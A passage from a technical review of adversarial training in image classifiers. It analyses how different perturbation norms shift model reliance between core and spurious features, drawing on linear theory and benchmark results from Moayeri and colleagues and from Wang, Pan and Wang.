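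They then trained other networks on images that kept the structure of a chosen frequency band and scrambled the rest. Favouring the middle band did not improve robustness and sometimes reduced it. Favouring low frequencies improved robustness only modestly, even though it changed the networks' frequency reliance much more than brain alignment had. The strong correlations therefore do not show that changing frequency reliance caused the robustness. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that a classifier built on the internal representations of an image-generating model was as insensitive to high frequencies as an adversarially trained network, but withstood only small perturbations.

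The choice of training norm also affects sensitivity to smooth changes. Slightly recolouring a whole image changes many pixels by a small amount, which fits within an L-infinity budget but may exceed an L2 budget. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), worst-case recolouring reduced accuracy from 90% to 34% for an L2-trained network, but only from 85% to 68% for an L-infinity-trained one. These results fit the linear account, in which L2 training leaves smooth, high-variance directions sensitive, although the two networks' training budgets were not equivalent.

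The effect of adversarial training also depends on which input directions a model is initially sensitive to. In the linear formula, the true weights determine this initial sensitivity. For networks, the architecture and task also matter. Chen and colleagues found that low- and middle-frequency perturbations cause much of the damage in standard vision transformers, unlike in convolutional networks. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that attacks on vision-language models succeeded 79% of the time when restricted to low frequencies and 82% when restricted to high frequencies. Random noise in either band also made the models about equally unstable. Adversarial training of such models may still shrink high-frequency sensitivity the most, but not all image models have the excess sensitivity to fine detail that it corrected in the 2019 networks.

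## When training shifts weight onto spurious features

Core features determine the target, while spurious features only correlate with it in the training data. When a model classifies photographs of land birds and water birds, the bird is the core feature and the background is a spurious one, because land birds usually appear on land and water birds on water. A model that relies on the background loses accuracy where this correlation doesn't hold. Adversarial training can increase that reliance, because it shrinks the weights on core features and putting weight on a correlated spurious feature can partly compensate.

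### What each norm takes from the core features

The earlier condition for the adversarially trained weights on Gaussian data rearranges to

$$\Sigma\, w = b - \tau g ,$$

where $b = \Sigma w_0$ holds each feature's covariance with the target and $g$ is again the gradient of the dual norm. With $\tau = 0$ this is ordinary least squares. Adversarial training therefore returns the least-squares weights for a problem in which the adversary has lowered the covariances by $\tau g$. An L2 budget lowers each covariance in proportion to the feature's weight. An L1 budget takes the whole amount from the features with the largest weight. An L-infinity budget takes $\tau$ from every feature with a positive weight, and can take up to $\tau$ from a feature with zero weight.

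Because spurious features have true weights of zero, L2 and L1 adversaries at first weaken only the core features, and training shifts weight onto the spurious ones to compensate. An L-infinity adversary can weaken both, since perturbing one feature doesn't limit how much it can perturb the others.

Suppose a core feature has variance 1 and a true weight of 1, and a spurious feature has correlation 0.8 with it. The table gives the change in the score per standard deviation of each feature (core / spurious) when $\lambda$ or $\tau$ is 0.5.

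| Standard deviation of the spurious feature | L2 training | L-infinity training | L1 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 / 0.10 | 0.50 / 0 | 0.44 / 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.53 / 0.25 | 0.50 / 0 | 0.36 / 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.46 / 0.38 | 0.17 / 0.42 | 0.26 / 0.51 |

L-infinity training puts no weight on the spurious feature until that feature's covariance with the target exceeds the core feature's, which happens at a standard deviation of 1.25. Beyond that point, the adversary needs a larger perturbation to cancel the spurious feature than to cancel the core one.

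At equal scales and correlation $\rho$, the squared error exceeds the noise by

$$(1 - w_1)^2 + w_2^2 - 2\rho\,(1 - w_1)\,w_2 .$$

The last term is the spurious feature's contribution, which compensates for the missing core weight. It lowers the L2-trained model's excess error to 0.09, slightly below the 0.11 of a model that uses only the core feature with the same $\lambda$. If the correlation disappears at test time, the L2-trained model's excess error rises to 0.28, while the core-only model's stays at 0.11.

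### Two core features and three spurious ones

Moayeri and colleagues studied this effect in a regression with five Gaussian features. The two core features have true weights of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The three spurious features have true weights of 0, and a parameter $\eta$ sets how strongly they correlate with the core features. With every feature at variance 1, the correlation between a spurious and a core feature is 0.32 at $\eta = 0.25$ and 0.55 at $\eta = 0.5$. The noise in the target has standard deviation 0.1. They minimized the expected loss from the Gaussian formula, so sampling error does not affect the results.

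Their measure of reliance is the share of the squared weights on spurious features,

$$\text{NFS}(w) = \frac{\sum_{j\ \text{spurious}} w_j^2}{\sum_j w_j^2} .$$

Under L1 and L2 budgets, this share rose as the budget grew. The proposed explanation is a game between the model and the adversary. If the model uses only core features, the adversary uses its whole budget to perturb them, and the unperturbed spurious features become comparatively more useful. At equilibrium, the model uses both core and spurious features.

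For L1 budgets, the share levels off at the fraction of features that are spurious, here 3/5, because the penalty on the largest weight eventually makes all weights equal. For L2 budgets, the weights become proportional to $b$ as they shrink to zero, so the share's limit depends on the correlation. It is 0.16 for $\eta = 0.25$, 0.36 for $\eta = 0.5$ and 0.53 for $\eta = 1$.

The spurious features' share of the weight can rise while their weights fall. In the two-feature example with equal scales, the spurious weight after L2 training peaks at 0.25 when $\lambda = 0.6$ and then declines as $\lambda$ increases, but the core weight declines faster. NFS also compares raw weights, so doubling a feature's values and halving its weight lowers its share without changing any prediction.

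Moayeri and colleagues found that models trained with L-infinity budgets did not rely on the spurious features when these had the same scale as the other features. When they multiplied the spurious features by a constant, reliance grew with both the constant and the budget. They conclude that L-infinity training increases reliance on spurious features only if those features have the larger scale.

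As a rule of thumb, it is good to expect a spurious feature to get weight when its scale is larger than that of the core features, but a somewhat larger scale is not always enough, and a larger scale is not always necessary. In the paper's regression, a spurious feature gets weight when its covariance with the target exceeds that of a core feature, which requires a scale of about 1.6 for $\eta = 0.5$ and 2.8 for $\eta = 0.25$. A spurious feature can also get weight without a larger scale if it is correlated with several core features. Suppose two uncorrelated core features have true weights of 1, a spurious feature has a correlation of 0.6 with each, and all three have variance 1. The spurious feature's covariance with the target is 1.2, against 1 for each core feature. L-infinity training with $\tau = 0.5$ gives the core features weights of 0.29 each and the spurious feature 0.36.

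Moayeri and colleagues measured the harm from relying on spurious features by training one model on the core features alone and another on all five features, with $\eta = 0.25$. For L-infinity training, they scaled the spurious features by 3, just past the threshold. They then shifted the test distribution by adding Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_Q^2$ to every coefficient that generates the spurious features. Either model could have the lower loss without this shift, but the model trained on all five features consistently deteriorated more under it.

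The design nearly guarantees the direction of this result, because the noise cannot affect the core-only model and adds an average of $5\sigma_Q^2\|w_S\|_2^2$ to the other model's squared error, where $w_S$ holds the spurious weights. On average, the noise leaves the covariance between core and spurious features unchanged, so the extra error comes from the added variation in the spurious features. The experiment does show that adversarial training makes the model sensitive to this noise, whereas least squares would not, since it recovers the true weights here.

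Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the theory assumes core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input. Backgrounds roughly fit this assumption, but features such as an object's colour do not. They also leave finite training sets to future work.

### Twenty image classifiers

They then tested whether adversarially trained networks rely more on backgrounds. The main set had ten ResNet18 and ten ResNet50 networks, which other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each architecture, five networks were trained with L2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five with L-infinity budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. When each group of five is ranked by budget, networks at the same rank had similar clean accuracy, which makes comparisons between the norms more reasonable. Comparisons with ordinary training are harder because the ordinary ResNet50 had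 75.8% clean accuracy, while the ResNet50s with the largest budgets had 56.1% (L2) and 54.5% (L-infinity).

Four of the five benchmarks separate the object from its surroundings:

- RIVAL10 (ten classes) and Salient ImageNet-1M (the original 1,000) have masks that mark the object or the core region. Adding noise inside or outside the mask shows which region matters more to accuracy.
- ImageNet-9 pastes objects onto new backgrounds, either from the same class or from a random class. The "background gap" is the difference in accuracy between the two.
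- Waterbirds pastes land and water birds onto land and water backgrounds. The two match in 95% of training images but in only half of the test images.

| Result relative to ordinary training | L2-trained | L-infinity-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Larger background gap on ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Larger accuracy gap on Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Lower relative sensitivity to the object on RIVAL10 | Yes | Yes |
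| Lower relative sensitivity to core regions on Salient ImageNet-1M | Yes | No |

The ResNet50 trained with an L2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy with random backgrounds, while the ordinary network lost 9.7%. The evidence for L2 training is consistent across these tests. For L-infinity training, the counts of five and six networks out of ten are about what one would expect with no general effect.

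Moayeri and colleagues conjecture that Salient ImageNet-1M differs from RIVAL10 because it has 1,000 classes rather than ten. With so many classes, a small change to a background may make it typical of another class, whereas RIVAL10's ten very different classes require a larger change. This conjecture fits the linear theory, but they did not measure the scale of the background features. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) had already found the RIVAL10 effect but had no explanation for it.

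The fifth benchmark, ObjectNet, has photographs of household objects in unusual places and positions. Accuracy on ObjectNet fell by more than the networks' lower ImageNet accuracy would predict. On ImageNet-C, which corrupts both object and background, the ratio of ImageNet-C accuracy to ImageNet accuracy stayed roughly constant. Moayeri and colleagues take this difference as evidence that broken spurious correlations caused the extra loss on ObjectNet. However, ObjectNet also changes the rotation and viewpoint of the objects, so backgrounds may explain only part of the extra loss. The ImageNet-C results also cover only noise, blur and digital corruptions, not weather effects such as fog.

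In the Waterbirds test, Moayeri and colleagues kept the ImageNet networks fixed and fitted only a new final layer, without an adversary. The result shows that adversarially trained representations make backgrounds easier or birds harder for that layer to use, but it doesn't show what adversarial training on Waterbirds itself would do.

Results from other networks mostly supported the main findings. A Wide ResNet50 trained with an L2 budget of 5 had a background gap 50% larger than that of its ordinary counterpart. But some L-infinity-trained Wide ResNets had smaller gaps than the ordinary network. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that lower accuracy leaves less room for a drop, but say their theory cannot explain a reduction in reliance.

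### When a spurious feature helps against attacks

A spurious feature that an adversary cannot easily change should improve robustness as long as its correlation with the label holds. Moayeri and colleagues tested this by tinting CIFAR-10 images. They made most images from five classes redder and most from the other five greener, and tinted a minority the opposite way. They then trained ResNet18 networks without an adversary and attacked them on test images that kept the correlation. A stronger correlation raised accuracy under attack up to four times as much as it raised clean accuracy.

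The tint added 0.25 to one colour channel, about eight times an L-infinity budget of 8/255, so an attack within that budget could not remove it. Changing brightness gave the same pattern, as did backgrounds in ImageNet-9, where fine-tuning and testing with matching backgrounds improved accuracy under attack more than clean accuracy in nearly all cases. These experiments contradict the general claim that adversarial vulnerability comes from spurious features, though some spurious features may still cause it.

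### Evidence from other image tests

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) tests how much classifiers rely on spurious features, using real photographs that contain a spurious object but not the class it suggests, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird. A classifier scores 1 if it always gives the class a higher probability on images that contain the class than on these photographs. Two adversarially trained ResNet50 networks scored 0.630 and 0.651, while the ordinary networks in the same comparison scored at least 0.80.

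The gap is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence about adversarial training. The ordinary networks had different architectures from the two robust ones and were more accurate on ImageNet, at over 80% compared with about 57%. The researchers also used one of the robust networks to find the spurious features and rank the photographs, which probably lowered its score. Training data made a clear difference even with the same architecture, as pretraining a ConvNeXt-L network on a larger version of ImageNet raised its score from 0.803 to 0.910. *Corner Cases* (2025) likewise cites evidence that reliance on spurious features depends more on the training data than on the training method.

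Adversarial training seems to have the opposite effect on texture. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) examines how it makes convolutional networks rely more on shape and less on texture, which is an improvement if the texture is spurious. The linear account is compatible with both effects, because fine texture is easier to alter within a small perturbation budget than a whole background. However, in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), adversarially trained networks generalized best at intermediate levels of shape bias, and this pattern appeared to follow the perturbation budget used in training.

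### A model in which L-infinity perturbations help

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analyse a case where ordinary training already relies on the spurious feature. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature is Gaussian with mean $y\mu_1$. The spurious feature has mean $y\mu_2$ with probability $\zeta$ and $-y\mu_2$ otherwise, so it is uncorrelated with the label when $\zeta = 0.5$. Each feature's separability, $m_1$ for the core feature and $m_2$ for the spurious one, is its squared mean divided by its variance. Their general model allows several dimensions per feature.

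The core feature is noisy here, so the spurious one adds useful information during training. With $\zeta = 0.95$ and both separabilities equal to 1, the paper's formula for the most accurate linear classifier gives the spurious feature about 0.76 times the weight of the core feature. This classifier correctly labels 92% of test inputs when both features' means agree with the label, but only 58% when the spurious feature's mean disagrees. Using the core feature alone would give 84% accuracy in both groups.

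Wang and colleagues replace adversarial training with a two-stage procedure. They fit a classifier to clean data, shift every sample in the direction that most reduces its margin, and fit a second classifier to the shifted data. They then compare the two classifiers on clean test data with $\zeta = 0.5$.

To compare norms, the L2 budget is set to $\sqrt{d}$ times the L-infinity budget. The two shifts then have the same L2 length and differ only in direction. But at this ratio the L2 ball contains the L-infinity ball, so the two adversaries are not equally strong.

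The calculations use means between 0.5 and 3, noise of variance 1, and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. L-infinity perturbations improved balanced accuracy over a wide range of separabilities when the correlation was moderate. When the correlation was strong, they raised it if the core feature was easier to separate and lowered it if the spurious feature was easier. L2 perturbations generally reduced balanced accuracy. Experiments on synthetic two-feature data gave matching patterns, both for the two-stage method and for adversarial training that recomputes the perturbation at every step.

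These conditions come from maps of computed accuracies. Wang and colleagues prove an equation for the second classifier's weights, but no theorem about when balanced accuracy rises. (The formula for group accuracy in the main text lacks a factor of ½ and can exceed 1; a derivation in the appendix has the correct form.) A budget of 0.01 moves the class means by less than 3%, so the maps show the direction of the effect better than its practical size. Wang and colleagues don't test real images, because the separability of features in images is hard to measure.

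They also support the link between the two-stage method and adversarial training only with experiments. For L-infinity perturbations, a short argument establishes most of the link. The worst perturbation depends on the weights only through their signs, so if the second classifier keeps the signs of the first, the shifted data it was fitted to are also its own worst case. Any other classifier has at least as high a loss on its own worst case as on those shifted data, where the second classifier already has the lowest loss. The second classifier therefore solves the adversarial training problem. The argument fails if a weight changes sign, because the fixed shift can then push a feature past zero and give it a negative weight, whereas adversarial training would stop the weight at zero. For L2 perturbations, the worst direction changes with the weights, so the two methods agree only approximately,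 when the perturbation budget is small.

### Whether the two papers conflict

A least-squares version of the second model shows why the conditions differ. Averaged over agreeing and disagreeing samples, the spurious feature's mean in the positive class is $(2\zeta - 1)\mu_2$. Least squares gives each feature a weight proportional to its average class mean divided by its variance within the class. The L-infinity perturbation subtracts $\varepsilon$ from both means and leaves the variances unchanged. The smaller mean loses the larger share, so relative reliance on the spurious feature falls if

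$$(2\zeta - 1)\,\mu_2 < \mu_1 .$$

With $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 2$, L-infinity perturbations reduce reliance on the spurious feature when $\zeta$ is below 0.75 and increase it when $\zeta$ is above 0.75. If the core feature has the larger mean, the perturbations reduce this reliance regardless of how strong the correlation is. These results match the pattern in the maps, although the boundary for the most accurate classifier can differ.

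The L2 perturbation shifts each feature in proportion to its weight. The spurious feature varies more within a class because some samples have the opposite mean, so its weight is smaller relative to its mean, and the perturbation removes a smaller share of that mean. When the two features have equal noise, L2 perturbations therefore always increase relative reliance on the spurious feature in this version.

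The two means in the inequality are also the features' covariances with the label, and the same comparison of covariances determined when L-infinity training used the spurious feature in the two-feature regression. The papers therefore agree about the mechanism but differ in how much weight ordinary training gives spurious features. In the regression of Moayeri and colleagues, the core features account for everything in the label except independent noise, so least squares gives the spurious features no weight, and reliance on them can only rise. In the setting of Wang and colleagues, ordinary training already relies positively on spurious features, and L-infinity training can reduce that reliance.

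Image classifiers are closer to the second case, since ordinary networks already use backgrounds. This could explain why some L-infinity-trained Wide ResNets have smaller background gaps. Testing this would require measuring how strongly object and background cues vary with the class, relative to the budget, which neither paper does.

### Perturbations shared across a domain

A different set of allowed perturbations can counter spurious features directly. In *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022), Xin, Wang and colleagues divide the training data into domains, such as photographs from different places, and tie the perturbations to domains instead of individual samples. They report that this removes features that vary between domains and improves accuracy when correlations change.

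*Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors* (2022) analyses domain-wise perturbations in a small model with a core feature equal to the label and a spurious feature that matches the label with probability $p$. When gradient descent stops after a finite time, the paper's lower bound on the spurious feature's relative contribution does not keep rising with $p$. A lower bound cannot guarantee that the contribution is small, but this gives some support to choosing perturbations that resemble the expected change between domains.
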